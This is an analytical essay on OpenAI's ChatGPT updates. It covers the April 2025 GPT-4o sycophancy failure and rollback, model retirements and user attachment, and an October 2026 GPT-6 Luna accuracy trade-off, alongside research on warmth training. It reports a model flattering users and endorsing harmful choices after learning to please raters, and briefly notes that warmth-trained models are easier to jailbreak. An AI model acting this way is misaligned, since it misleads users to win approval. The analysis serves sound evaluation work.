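The scores came partly from offline evaluations, in which a model answers prepared questions before any user sees it. These covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as models that mirror the user, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process.

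OpenAI had good reason to look for sycophancy, because its Model Spec instructed models to avoid it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. A model could do well on every personality question OpenAI asked and still praise bad ideas if none of the questions included a bad idea that the user was proud of.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users. People who wanted encouragement to stop their medication were not trying to misuse ChatGPT. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health, but did not publish the results. Its tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress over time and did not block launches directly. OpenAI might have treated a sycophancy test the same way if it had had one.

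OpenAI's A/B tests measured whether users liked the model, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The A/B test was a poor check on an update that OpenAI had trained partly on users' ratings. If the model had learned to flatter people for a thumbs-up, the flattery would also have raised its score in the test, so it could explain the good result. OpenAI criticized the tests more mildly, saying they lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

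It is also possible that most users liked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it, but those users may not have been typical. If so, a larger A/B test would have shown the same preference with more certainty, without measuring the harm, which lay in what the model encouraged people to believe and do.

The people who tested the model by hand came closest to catching the problem, but accounts of what they found conflict. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about its change of tone and style. It said nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected to HH's over-the-top validation. Three employees told them that, before the launch, the team had set up a Slack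 channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the team discussed sycophancy informally and the official test reports never mentioned it. But if the employees are right, the hands-on tests did catch the problem, and OpenAI overruled them.

OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts against the good results from users and chose to launch, a decision it later called wrong. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the testers should have had a veto unless someone could first explain what was bothering them and persuade them to approve the launch. OpenAI promised to let such concerns block future launches even when the numbers look good.

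### Rival explanations

OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April). Three days later, it attributed the problem to a combination of changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined the components of HH that week and found a single cause, the excessive weight they had given to exchanges that users liked.

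These accounts are compatible, because giving one signal more weight leaves less for the others. But they differ on the role of memory and fresher data. If the feedback signal was too strong, HH might have been just as sycophantic without those changes.

It is unclear how new the feedback signal was. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had collected the ratings for years but apparently never used them this way before. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, interpreted OpenAI's account the same way. Yet on 29 April OpenAI had described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the ordinary ways it taught its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing The Wall Street Journal, also reports that the company trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices in millions of comparisons between two replies. User approval may therefore have influenced GPT-4o well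 before April. That would help explain why Altman blamed more than one update, and it would mean that the new signal added to an existing pressure.

The system prompt is another possible cause. Georgetown Law notes that McLaughlin wrote on X that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison suspected that OpenAI's fix included deleting the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", but OpenAI did not confirm this. OpenAI's post of 2 May mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy. Sunday's patch doesn't establish whether the system prompt was the cause, because an instruction can also suppress a habit that comes from the model's weights, as with the goblins.

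Unlike in March, outsiders could not use the API to separate the prompt's effects from the model's. The April version was available only in ChatGPT at launch, according to Neowin, and OpenAI began removing it three days later.

### Bundling or a missing test

People might conclude from the case that OpenAI changed too much at once. On this view, each change looked good alone but the combination did damage, and a company that released the changes one by one would have noticed when the flattery began. Mowshowitz adds that new reward signals can undo earlier fixes, so old problems can return.

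The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI said that the individual changes had looked beneficial, but it had no launch test for sycophancy when it judged them. In the worked example, one new signal makes flattery nine times as common, yet the candid reply is still clearly more common. A real change could have had the same effect and still passed OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's post contains no ablation, so it does not show how sycophantic the model would have been with only the feedback signal, or with every change except that one. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

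OpenAI also lacked a test for sycophancy. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, welcomed the company's plain admission of this and hoped it would now test for every goal in the Model Spec. A good sycophancy test of the finished model could have caught the problem whether it came from one change, several changes or the system prompt.

This view has a weakness too. OpenAI launched the update despite warnings from its own staff, so it might also have launched it despite a worrying sycophancy score if the A/B results were good. And a test of the finished model would have shown that HH was sycophantic, but not which change to remove.

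On the published evidence, the missing test is the better-supported explanation for why the fault reached users, because OpenAI admits the test was missing and the explanation holds whatever caused the fault. Bundling is a plausible but unproven explanation for how the fault arose. Bundling did make the remedy worse, because OpenAI could not remove the flattery without losing HH's other changes, and it rolled back only as far as GG to avoid losing more.

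OpenAI could settle much of this by running one sycophancy test on four models: GG, HH, GG with only the new feedback signal added, and HH trained without that signal. If GG with the signal were nearly as sycophantic as HH, the signal would explain most of the failure. If adding the signal to GG had little effect, and HH without it also behaved well, the failure would have come from combining the changes. Running HH with GG's system prompt would show how much the prompt contributed.

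Some of the necessary models may already exist, because OpenAI built many candidates with different recipes before it chose HH. If it kept them, it could compare their sycophancy without training anything new. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 which benchmarks OpenAI had used, how the April update had scored on them and who had approved the release. On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could include comparisons of the candidates, but the public may never see what OpenAI gives investigators.

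## GPT-5 and GPT-6.2: users who wanted the new model's abilities and the old one's manner

A bundled update can harm users even when every part of it works. If a company replaces a model with one that reasons better but talks differently, people who want the better reasoning have to accept the new manner too. ChatGPT users complained about this when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and again when GPT-6.2 came out in November 2026.

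### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users. OpenAI described it as a "single auto-switching system" that combined the best of its previous models. Paying users could still choose between GPT-5 and a slower reasoning version but lost access to GPT-4o, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*.

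Users soon complained that GPT-5 was cold and distant. Clubic's *Comment OpenAI tente de maîtriser la « personnalité » de ChatGPT version 2025* (2025) reported that OpenAI had tried to make the model less sycophantic, so the colder tone probably came partly from correcting the fault that had led to the April rollback. The automatic switching between quick and reasoning versions could also have contributed, if the two wrote differently. Users' posts aren't enough to separate these causes.

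Within days, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". Free users didn't get GPT-4o back, but according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Altman said that it would remain available to paying users and that OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. On X he promised "plenty of notice" of any later retirement. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

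Even subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get its answers. OpenAI had begun sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to its reasoning models. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant to handle these parts, and said it would send them to that model whenever a user had selected a non-reasoning one. GPT-4o was a non-reasoning model, so its users could apparently get a GPT-5 reply in the conversations where they cared most about manner.

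OpenAI also changed how it worked on tone in August 2025, when its head of research, Mark Chen, moved the 14 researchers of the Model Behavior team into the larger post-training team. Clubic describes the move as a response to the complaints about GPT-5, and says the aim was to build personality into model development instead of adjusting it afterwards. This might help OpenAI notice sooner when a model has a manner users dislike, but it also ties manner more closely to the training that produces a model's abilities.

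OpenAI said the feedback about GPT-4o shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it released in November and December 2025. It kept adjusting the default tone in 2026, with two changes to GPT-5.2 Instant early in the year, fewer caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant in March, and fewer long, bulleted replies from GPT-5.5 Instant in May. No single default could suit both the people who missed GPT-4o's warmth and those who had found it cloying.

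### GPT-4o's second retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that the personality improvements were now in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users.

That percentage probably understates demand among the people who had a choice. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) noted that only paying subscribers could use the model selector, and OpenAI did not say whether its 0.1% included free users. If it did, and if 5% of users paid (an invented figure), then 2% of subscribers were choosing GPT-4o every day, which is still a small minority. The figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o only occasionally, and it doesn't measure how much anyone depended on it.

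GPT-4o's remaining users disliked GPT-5.2's safeguards, which OpenAI had added to detect possible health problems and to discourage the kind of relationship these users had formed with GPT-4o. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to increase isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Some of the coldness these users noticed was therefore a safety measure, and OpenAI could not have fully restored the old manner without weakening that measure.

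Others complained about the writing itself. According to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and Other ChatGPT Models Next Month*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, Altman acknowledged that GPT-5.2's writing had got worse and said his team had put reasoning, programming and tool use first.

Quiroz-Gutierrez asked two clinicians about people's attachment to GPT-4o. The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber found it unsurprising, since people also form strong feelings for cars and houses. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist, said a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, and that some users might grieve for it as they would for a friend. Neither had studied GPT-4o's users, but their comments make it plausible that withdrawing a model can hurt people. Keeping GPT-4o might also have hurt some users. After the April 2025 rollback, ChatGPT was running a version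 Altman had considered too sycophantic, so part of the warmth users missed may have been flattery.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that old conversations continued on newer models after the retirement. Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, their own configured versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April. Voice and image generation did not change. OpenAI said that both used a "similar base model" to GPT-4o but were different models from the one that wrote text. By early 2026, OpenAI could therefore withdraw the chat model without changing the image generator.

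GPT-4o also stayed in the API, and some users tried to build their own replacement for ChatGPT with it. They could use GPT-4o's weights this way, but they had to supply the standing instructions and any memory of past chats themselves. They also needed the right snapshot, since OpenAI had used the name GPT-4o for many versions.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Sol

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 more gently in October 2026. Users who had chosen "Latest" in the menu moved to GPT-6, while those who had explicitly selected GPT-5.6 Sol kept it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* states that the rollout "does not retire older selectable models".

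GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in ChatGPT when GPT-6 arrived, but not for long after the next model. GPT-6.2 Sol reached ordinary chat on 23 November, and OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would leave ChatGPT on 23 December (Blake, 2026, *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*). OpenAI said it would generally retire models two generations old as new ones arrived, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発*. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 counted as two generations, although they reached ordinary chat less than seven weeks apart. The chat version of GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 6 August, will have lasted about four and a half months, compared with 21 months for GPT-4o, apart from its brief removal.

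Infobae (2026) reported hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asking OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 Sol. Some users said that GPT-6 condensed texts too much and lost nuance, while others found GPT-5.6 Sol more reliable for cybersecurity. ASCII.jp quoted one user who compared the retirement to losing a friend. These posts don't show how many users were unhappy, and some of the complaints concerned GPT-6 rather than its successor. Even an accurate complaint may not identify what changed. Worse help with cybersecurity, for instance, could come from stricter safety checks around the model.

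OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6.2 don't help GPT-5.6 users much either. They compare it with GPT-6, so users moving from GPT-5.6 can't tell from them how much ability they will gain in exchange for the change of manner.

### The merger of Chat and Work

A day after GPT-6.2 became available in ordinary chat, OpenAI began merging ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes for a small group of Pro subscribers. Chat was for conversation, and Work was for tasks such as preparing presentations. OpenAI plans to extend the merged version to more users in December.

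TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* takes its title from a Reddit post by an early user, who also disliked the constant offers of further help and lists of options. TechRadar's writer, who did not yet have the merged version, asked "How are you?" in both existing modes, Work and Chat. Work replied that it was doing well and that it was good to hear from him. Chat added a smiley and a joke about the week's AI news, then asked how he was. The replies illustrate the difference people were describing, but this was a single question, and either mode might have answered differently on a second try.

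The merger could have changed the tone if the new interface used Work's system prompt, did not apply a user's saved personality settings, or ran a different model. The models might differ even if they shared a name. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 Sol to Work in September, it said the Work models were separate from those in Chat, and GPT-6 Sol did not reach Chat until October.

TechRadar reported that users in the trial could get a more chat-like experience by selecting "Latest" in the model menu. If that works reliably, the merged interface alone does not cause the colder tone, and the cause is more likely the model or instructions that come with a particular menu choice. TechRadar did not know whether OpenAI would keep this option.

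The merger will also put Chat and Work under one usage allowance, though conversations with the fast Instant setting will not count towards it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most subscribers should not reach their limits more often, but that heavy users of both modes might, according to Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* (2026). Some of the anger concerns these limits. A subscriber who threatens to leave over the merger may be objecting to the tone, the allowance or both, and OpenAI would need a different remedy for each.

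### What personality settings can restore

OpenAI's main response to people who miss an older model's manner is to let them change the newer model's style. Users can choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth, enthusiasm and the use of emojis.

A setting changes the instructions the model receives but does not bring back the old weights. The new model's response to an instruction to be warm depends on its training, so the same setting can produce different replies after an update. The controls also cover only qualities that OpenAI has named. Suppose a novelist liked how GPT-4o picked up a minor character and suggested an odd turn for the story. She could ask GPT-6.2 to be friendlier and perhaps get a more cheerful editor, but no control covers the habit she misses. She could describe it in her own instructions if she could put it into words.

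Some GPT-5.6 users objected on Reddit that moving their documents and settings to a new model would not reproduce GPT-5.6's conversational rhythm or the feel of writing with it. They had not tested this blind, so familiarity may explain some of the difference. Still, the claim is plausible because much of a model's manner comes from post-training.

Settings also don't completely separate style from the rest of the model. The goblin habit showed that training for one optional style can alter the default. A change of tone can also reduce accuracy, as it did with GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. Users can turn off "Layout and visuals" to get fewer of the visual elements that came with GPT-6, but OpenAI warns that this does not restore a text-only mode.

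### Notice periods and computing capacity

Advance notice of a model's retirement gives people time to finish a project or rewrite their instructions, but it cannot preserve what they liked about the model. OpenAI's notice periods have varied widely. GPT-5 and GPT-4o left ChatGPT on the same day, but OpenAI gave about three months' notice for GPT-5 and 15 days' notice for GPT-4o. When GPT-5.2 came out, OpenAI said it would keep GPT-5.1 for three months, according to BGR's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Week* (2025). TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reported that developers using GPT-5 through the API got six months' notice.

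| Model | End of access | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | About 3 months |
| GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT | 11 March 2026 | 3 months |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5 in the API | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT | 23 December 2026 | About 30 days |

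OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise of "plenty of notice", although its users had known since August that he had only postponed its retirement.

OpenAI says that retiring old models frees computing capacity and lets more people use its better ones. Demand for those models has grown. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. The large models' share of requests therefore grew about 2.5-fold. These figures cover only businesses and don't measure the computing power each request needs.

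An old model can be expensive to keep even if few people use it, because its weights have to stay in the memory of a group of chips that then sit partly idle. The saving from retiring GPT-4o was probably limited, because OpenAI kept running it for developers. OpenAI has not published how many people still use GPT-5.6 Sol. If many do, most of their questions will move to GPT-6.2 Sol and need computing power there, so the saving depends on whether the new model is cheaper to run or makes fuller use of the chips.

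Reddit users suggested keeping older models in the menu, with tighter limits or an extra charge if necessary. OpenAI already lets Enterprise and Edu workspaces switch on some older models for a limited transition period. A capped, paid option would solve much of the capacity problem, since the people who wanted an old model would cover its cost or use it less. This seems a reasonable solution for GPT-5.6 Sol, unless the cost is far higher than OpenAI has publicly suggested. The case for bringing back GPT-4o is weaker, because a surcharge wouldn't reduce its sycophancy.

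## GPT-6 Luna in October 2026: what a change of tone cost in accuracy

OpenAI changed the model behind free ChatGPT twice in October 2026. On the 7th it announced GPT-6, with new abilities and a new way of laying out answers. On the 29th it updated GPT-6 Luna, the version for free users, to make it briefer and less flattering. The updated Luna made more factual errors than the previous version. Because the second release changed much less than the first, it shows more clearly how a change in conversational style can affect accuracy.

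### The broad release of 7 October

GPT-6 came with Intelligent UI, which adds diagrams and interactive elements to answers. It could begin answering while still reasoning or searching, then add further findings without another prompt. According to OpenAI, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, while users of the free and cheap Go plans began getting GPT-6 Luna a day later.

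Any of these changes could affect how accurate ChatGPT seemed. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and GPT-6 begins with a reassuring general answer, then finishes a search and adds a warning. The complete reply is correct, but it would mislead anyone who stopped reading before the warning. A model that searched first could have opened with the warning, even without any more medical knowledge.

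The name GPT-6 Luna also covered more than one model. As with Sol, the version in Work and Codex, released on 22 September, was separate from the one in ordinary chat. OpenAI had done the same in the previous generation, keeping the July version of GPT-5.6 Luna in Work and Codex when it gave chat users the August version. September scores for GPT-6 Luna therefore may not apply to the model that free users got in October.

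### The narrow release of 29 October

OpenAI said the second release was meant to make answers more concise and less excessively flattering. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* explains that the update went to free users, Go users and people who had not signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got the new Luna only after using up their GPT-6 messages. A subscriber whose replies suddenly became shorter and drier had probably reached that limit, since OpenAI had not changed GPT-6 Sol.

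OpenAI was under some pressure over flattery. Tom's Guide cites a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March, that tested 11 models on personal dilemmas. The models sided with the person asking 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering replies and became more convinced that they were right. On 14 October Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiding features that made ChatGPT extraordinarily eager to please.

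OpenAI published an addendum to Luna's system card with the update. Infobae (2026) reported these results from it:

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average reply length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 | −11.6% |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 | −2.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 | −4.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 | −1.7 |
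| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 | −0.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 | −3.05 |

Infobae reports the length alongside the HealthBench scores, so the figure probably describes replies to health questions. Replies on other subjects may have shrunk by a different amount.

The addendum also compares factual errors on six measures. On all six, the 29 October version had a higher error rate than the 7 October version and a lower one than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed these rates only in a chart, and Infobae does not estimate them, so the increase since 7 October could be a fraction of a point or several points.

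### What the tests measure

HealthBench consists of health conversations that a model has to answer in its own words. Doctors wrote a scoring checklist for each one. For example, the checklist for a question about a baby's fever might give points for asking the baby's exact age and for naming the signs that call for emergency care. A model can lose points for leaving something out even if everything it wrote was true, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half of the answers were wrong.

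Longer replies tend to cover more of a checklist, so a model can raise its score by writing more. The length adjustment is meant to remove this advantage. Without the adjustment, the new Luna's main score would presumably have fallen further.

HealthBench Hard contains the more difficult questions, HealthBench Professional is the version for clinical work, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several doctors agreed were important. Luna's Consensus score fell from 95.0 to 93.3, so the points it missed rose by about a third, from 5.0 to 6.7. OpenAI built HealthBench with its own network of doctors and runs the tests itself. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* noted that OpenAI had reported results for an earlier free model without publishing them for outside review.

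MentalHealthBench covers situations involving mental health. OpenAI's system card of 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists it separately from the tests with simulated users. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on that type of test in August.

The same card has sections on hallucinations (false or invented statements) and on cases flagged by users. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026), OpenAI tests factuality on real conversations in which users had reported an error, with identifying details removed. The test therefore contains many questions that an earlier model got wrong. If many of those wrong answers came from GPT-5.6 Luna, the test makes that model look worse than it is and exaggerates the improvement in both October versions. The comparison between the two October versions should be much less affected, because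 users had presumably flagged the errors before either came out.

If OpenAI counts the share of answers with at least one error, shorter answers can lower the error rate even when the model's claims are no more accurate. For example, if an answer makes 25 factual claims, each with a 0.4% chance of being wrong (both numbers are invented), the chance that it contains at least one error is 1 − 0.996²⁵, or about 9.5%. With three fewer claims, the chance falls to about 8.4%, although the error rate per claim is still 0.4%.

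If OpenAI instead measures the share of claims that are false, shorter answers can make a model look less accurate. An answer with one false claim out of 25 has an error rate of 4%. If the model cuts three true claims and keeps the false one, the rate rises to 4.5%, although the number of errors hasn't changed.

In August, OpenAI counted answers with at least one factual error. If most of the six measures in the addendum work that way, the loss of some text is a poor explanation for the rise. Shortening an answer could still cause an error by removing a qualification. For example, many medicines are safe for most adults, but it would be false to call them simply "safe".

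### Whether the differences are noise

Infobae gives a standard error for only one of the scores, the new version's on MentalHealthBench. It is about 0.97 points, which is how far the score would typically move if OpenAI repeated the test with a fresh sample. If the old version's score had the same standard error and the two scores varied independently, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.97² + 0.97²), or about 1.37 points.

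The score fell by 3.05 points, or about 2.2 standard errors. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 2.6% of the time, so the fall is probably real. Its size is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.7 points. The true loss could be trivial or nearly twice the reported one.

This calculation may be too cautious. Both versions presumably answered the same questions, and a hard question lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less than the calculation assumes. If the correlation between the two scores were 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be 0.97 and the fall would be 3.1 standard errors. OpenAI could calculate the standard error exactly from the results for each question.

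The other results also support a real decline. All five health scores fell, although the HealthBench variants overlap and so aren't separate evidence. Errors rose on all six factual measures. If the two versions were equally accurate and the measures were independent, all six would rise by chance once in 64 tries. The measures probably aren't fully independent, so a chance result is somewhat more likely than that.

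A standard error doesn't cover mistakes in running or reporting a test. On 22 September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original test. Astra's reported hallucination rate also changed after its launch. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI first reported 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, and later restored the original pair. Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's by the first pair and 4.7 times by the second. The Luna addendum shows no sign of such a mistake, but even a small one could matter when the difference is only two or three points.

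### What the comparison shows about the cause

There is fairly good reason to blame the change of style for the loss of accuracy. Both October versions had the same name and safeguards. OpenAI announced no new abilities or features for the second, only a change of style, so it was not a bundled update by the definition used here. With the 7 October release, by contrast, nobody outside OpenAI could have separated the effects of the new model from those of the new layout and the early answers.

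However, OpenAI made Luna less flattering and briefer at the same time, and either change could have caused the errors. A model that has learned to keep its replies short might also reason less before it answers. OpenAI has not said whether this happened.

The update may have included other training. OpenAI gave the new version its own date and safety results, which suggests new weights rather than a new line in the system prompt. OpenAI also published a new version of its Model Spec in October. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules so that tone could adapt to each person. If OpenAI trained the new Luna on the revised rules, the training could have changed more than its compliments and the length of its replies.

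Two training runs with the same aims do not produce identical models, so retraining alone can make a model slightly less accurate. The standard error in the addendum shows how precisely OpenAI measured each version of Luna, but not how much one training run differs from the next. To separate the effect of the new tone from that of retraining, OpenAI would need to compare the new Luna with a version retrained in the same way but without the change of tone.

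OpenAI's earlier releases show that shorter answers need not be less accurate. The Decoder reported that the August update aimed to answer simple questions directly, with just enough context, and that OpenAI found far fewer factual errors in the updated models than in GPT-5.5 Instant. In September, Help Net Security reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Sol and Luna gave slightly shorter answers in technical conversations without losing substance. Sol also made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor. Those were new models, so their better abilities could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by the shorter style.

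That may also be true of GPT-6 Luna. If OpenAI had waited three weeks and launched it with the briefer style, people would naturally have compared it with GPT-5.6 Luna and seen fewer factual errors on all six measures. Nobody outside the company would have known that a more accurate version had existed. The loss of accuracy became visible only because OpenAI released the new model and the new style separately and published a comparison with the version of 7 October.

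### An experiment on warmth

The Luna update has not been tested in a controlled experiment, but researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute have run one on other models. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports how often five models gave wrong answers after being trained to write more warmly. The revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in *Nature* in April 2026, extends one of the controls to GPT-4o and confirms with human raters that the trained models seemed warmer.

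The five models were GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Small. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply as if it came from the user's closest and most supportive friend, while keeping every fact, and checked 50 of the rewrites by hand. They then trained each model to imitate the warmer replies.

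To measure warmth, the researchers used an older model, GPT-2, to calculate how likely a piece of text was to follow different openings. In simplified form, the score is

log P(text | "My friend said") − log P(text | "The stranger said").

A higher score means the text sounds more like something a friend would say. Scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model as it stood after the second pass.

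The test questions had answers that the researchers could check. There were 500 each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.43 points.

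The researchers also added a sentence to the questions to express a feeling, an attitude towards the model or a mistaken belief. This changed the gap between the warm and the original models:

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
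| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues report increases of 10 to 30 points in their abstract. That range is well above the averages and presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question. The average of 7.4 points is a better guide for an ordinary question.

### What the controls ruled out

Training a model on a narrow set of examples can damage it in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers tested general ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad multiple-choice exam and on school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the exam. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. They had apparently kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. A company that ran only the standard exams could miss the loss of reliability.

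Length was another possible explanation, because the warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877. Across the whole experiment, each extra 100 characters went with 0.32 points fewer errors, so the 143-character difference would account for about 0.46 points. When the researchers controlled for length, the effect of warmth fell by almost exactly that much, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

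The most important control was a set of cold models. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the same replies to be concise, direct and free of emotion, then trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Since both sets of models had gone through similar training on the same conversations, the training process alone can't explain the warm models' loss of accuracy. The control is weaker for GPT-4o, because the original training setting made the cold version unstable and the researchers had to use a gentler one. They also acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

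Finally, the researchers used a system prompt, without any training, to ask three of the models to be warm. Errors often rose here too, but the increases were smaller and less consistent. ChatGPT's personality settings also work through instructions, so a user who makes ChatGPT warmer might lose some accuracy. The researchers did not test ChatGPT, so the size of any loss is unknown from this experiment.

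### How far the experiment applies to Luna

All five models date from 2024, and none reasons at length before answering, as GPT-6 can. The researchers also limited each answer to 300 tokens, roughly 1,200 characters of English, while Luna's answers average about 3,000 characters. Ibrahim and colleagues say that companies may have better training methods, and that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare. The exact figures therefore probably don't apply to current models, but the direction of the effect is more likely to apply, since it appeared in all five models and, less consistently, with a simple instruction.

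Independent work from 2026 partly supports this finding. The Meta study discussed with the April 2025 update used rewards instead of imitation and found a modest effect in the same direction. Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training also makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into producing harmful output. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no change in refusals. The disagreement may come from the tests, since a model can refuse a plain request and still comply with a clever one.

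Cheung and Yang then asked whether the problem came from warmth itself or from how researchers build the training data. They rewrote the users' side of the conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies. They report that this reduced the problem in experiments on four models. This may be because warm replies in ordinary conversations seldom contradict anyone, so a model that imitates them learns to give in as well as to be kind. To improve accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they leave open whether this would work.

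The warmth experiment does not explain Luna's errors, because OpenAI did not make Luna warmer. It removed flattery and shortened the answers, which is much closer to what the researchers did to the cold models. Ibrahim and colleagues published the full instructions for the cold rewrites, which call for concise, direct messages without encouraging words or reassurance. On that evidence, Luna should have stayed about as accurate as before or improved slightly, but it became less accurate.

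A difference in training may explain this. The cold rewrites had to keep every factual detail, so the models trained on them learned to drop the encouragement and keep the information. OpenAI has not described how it trained Luna to be concise, but if it rewarded short answers in general, Luna could have learned to leave out qualifications and checks as well as compliments.

The link between length and errors in the warmth experiment is too weak to show whether shorter answers made Luna less accurate. If it applied to Luna, cutting 391 characters would add about 1.25 points of error. But that estimate comes from different models writing much shorter answers, and it describes a correlation. Harder questions or weaker models might produce both shorter answers and more errors.

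Flattery, or unearned praise, also differs from warmth, which Ibrahim and colleagues define as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions. A doctor can be kind to a patient without praising a foolish diet, and a model could in principle stop flattering users and stay warm. The experiment did not test this, because its cold versions lost reassurance, empathy and encouragement together.

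### What the accuracy tests leave out

Unearned praise is also a kind of inaccuracy. If the old Luna told someone that a weak business plan was brilliant and the new one does not, the new one is more truthful in a way that matters to that person. HealthBench and counts of factual errors would probably miss most of this improvement.

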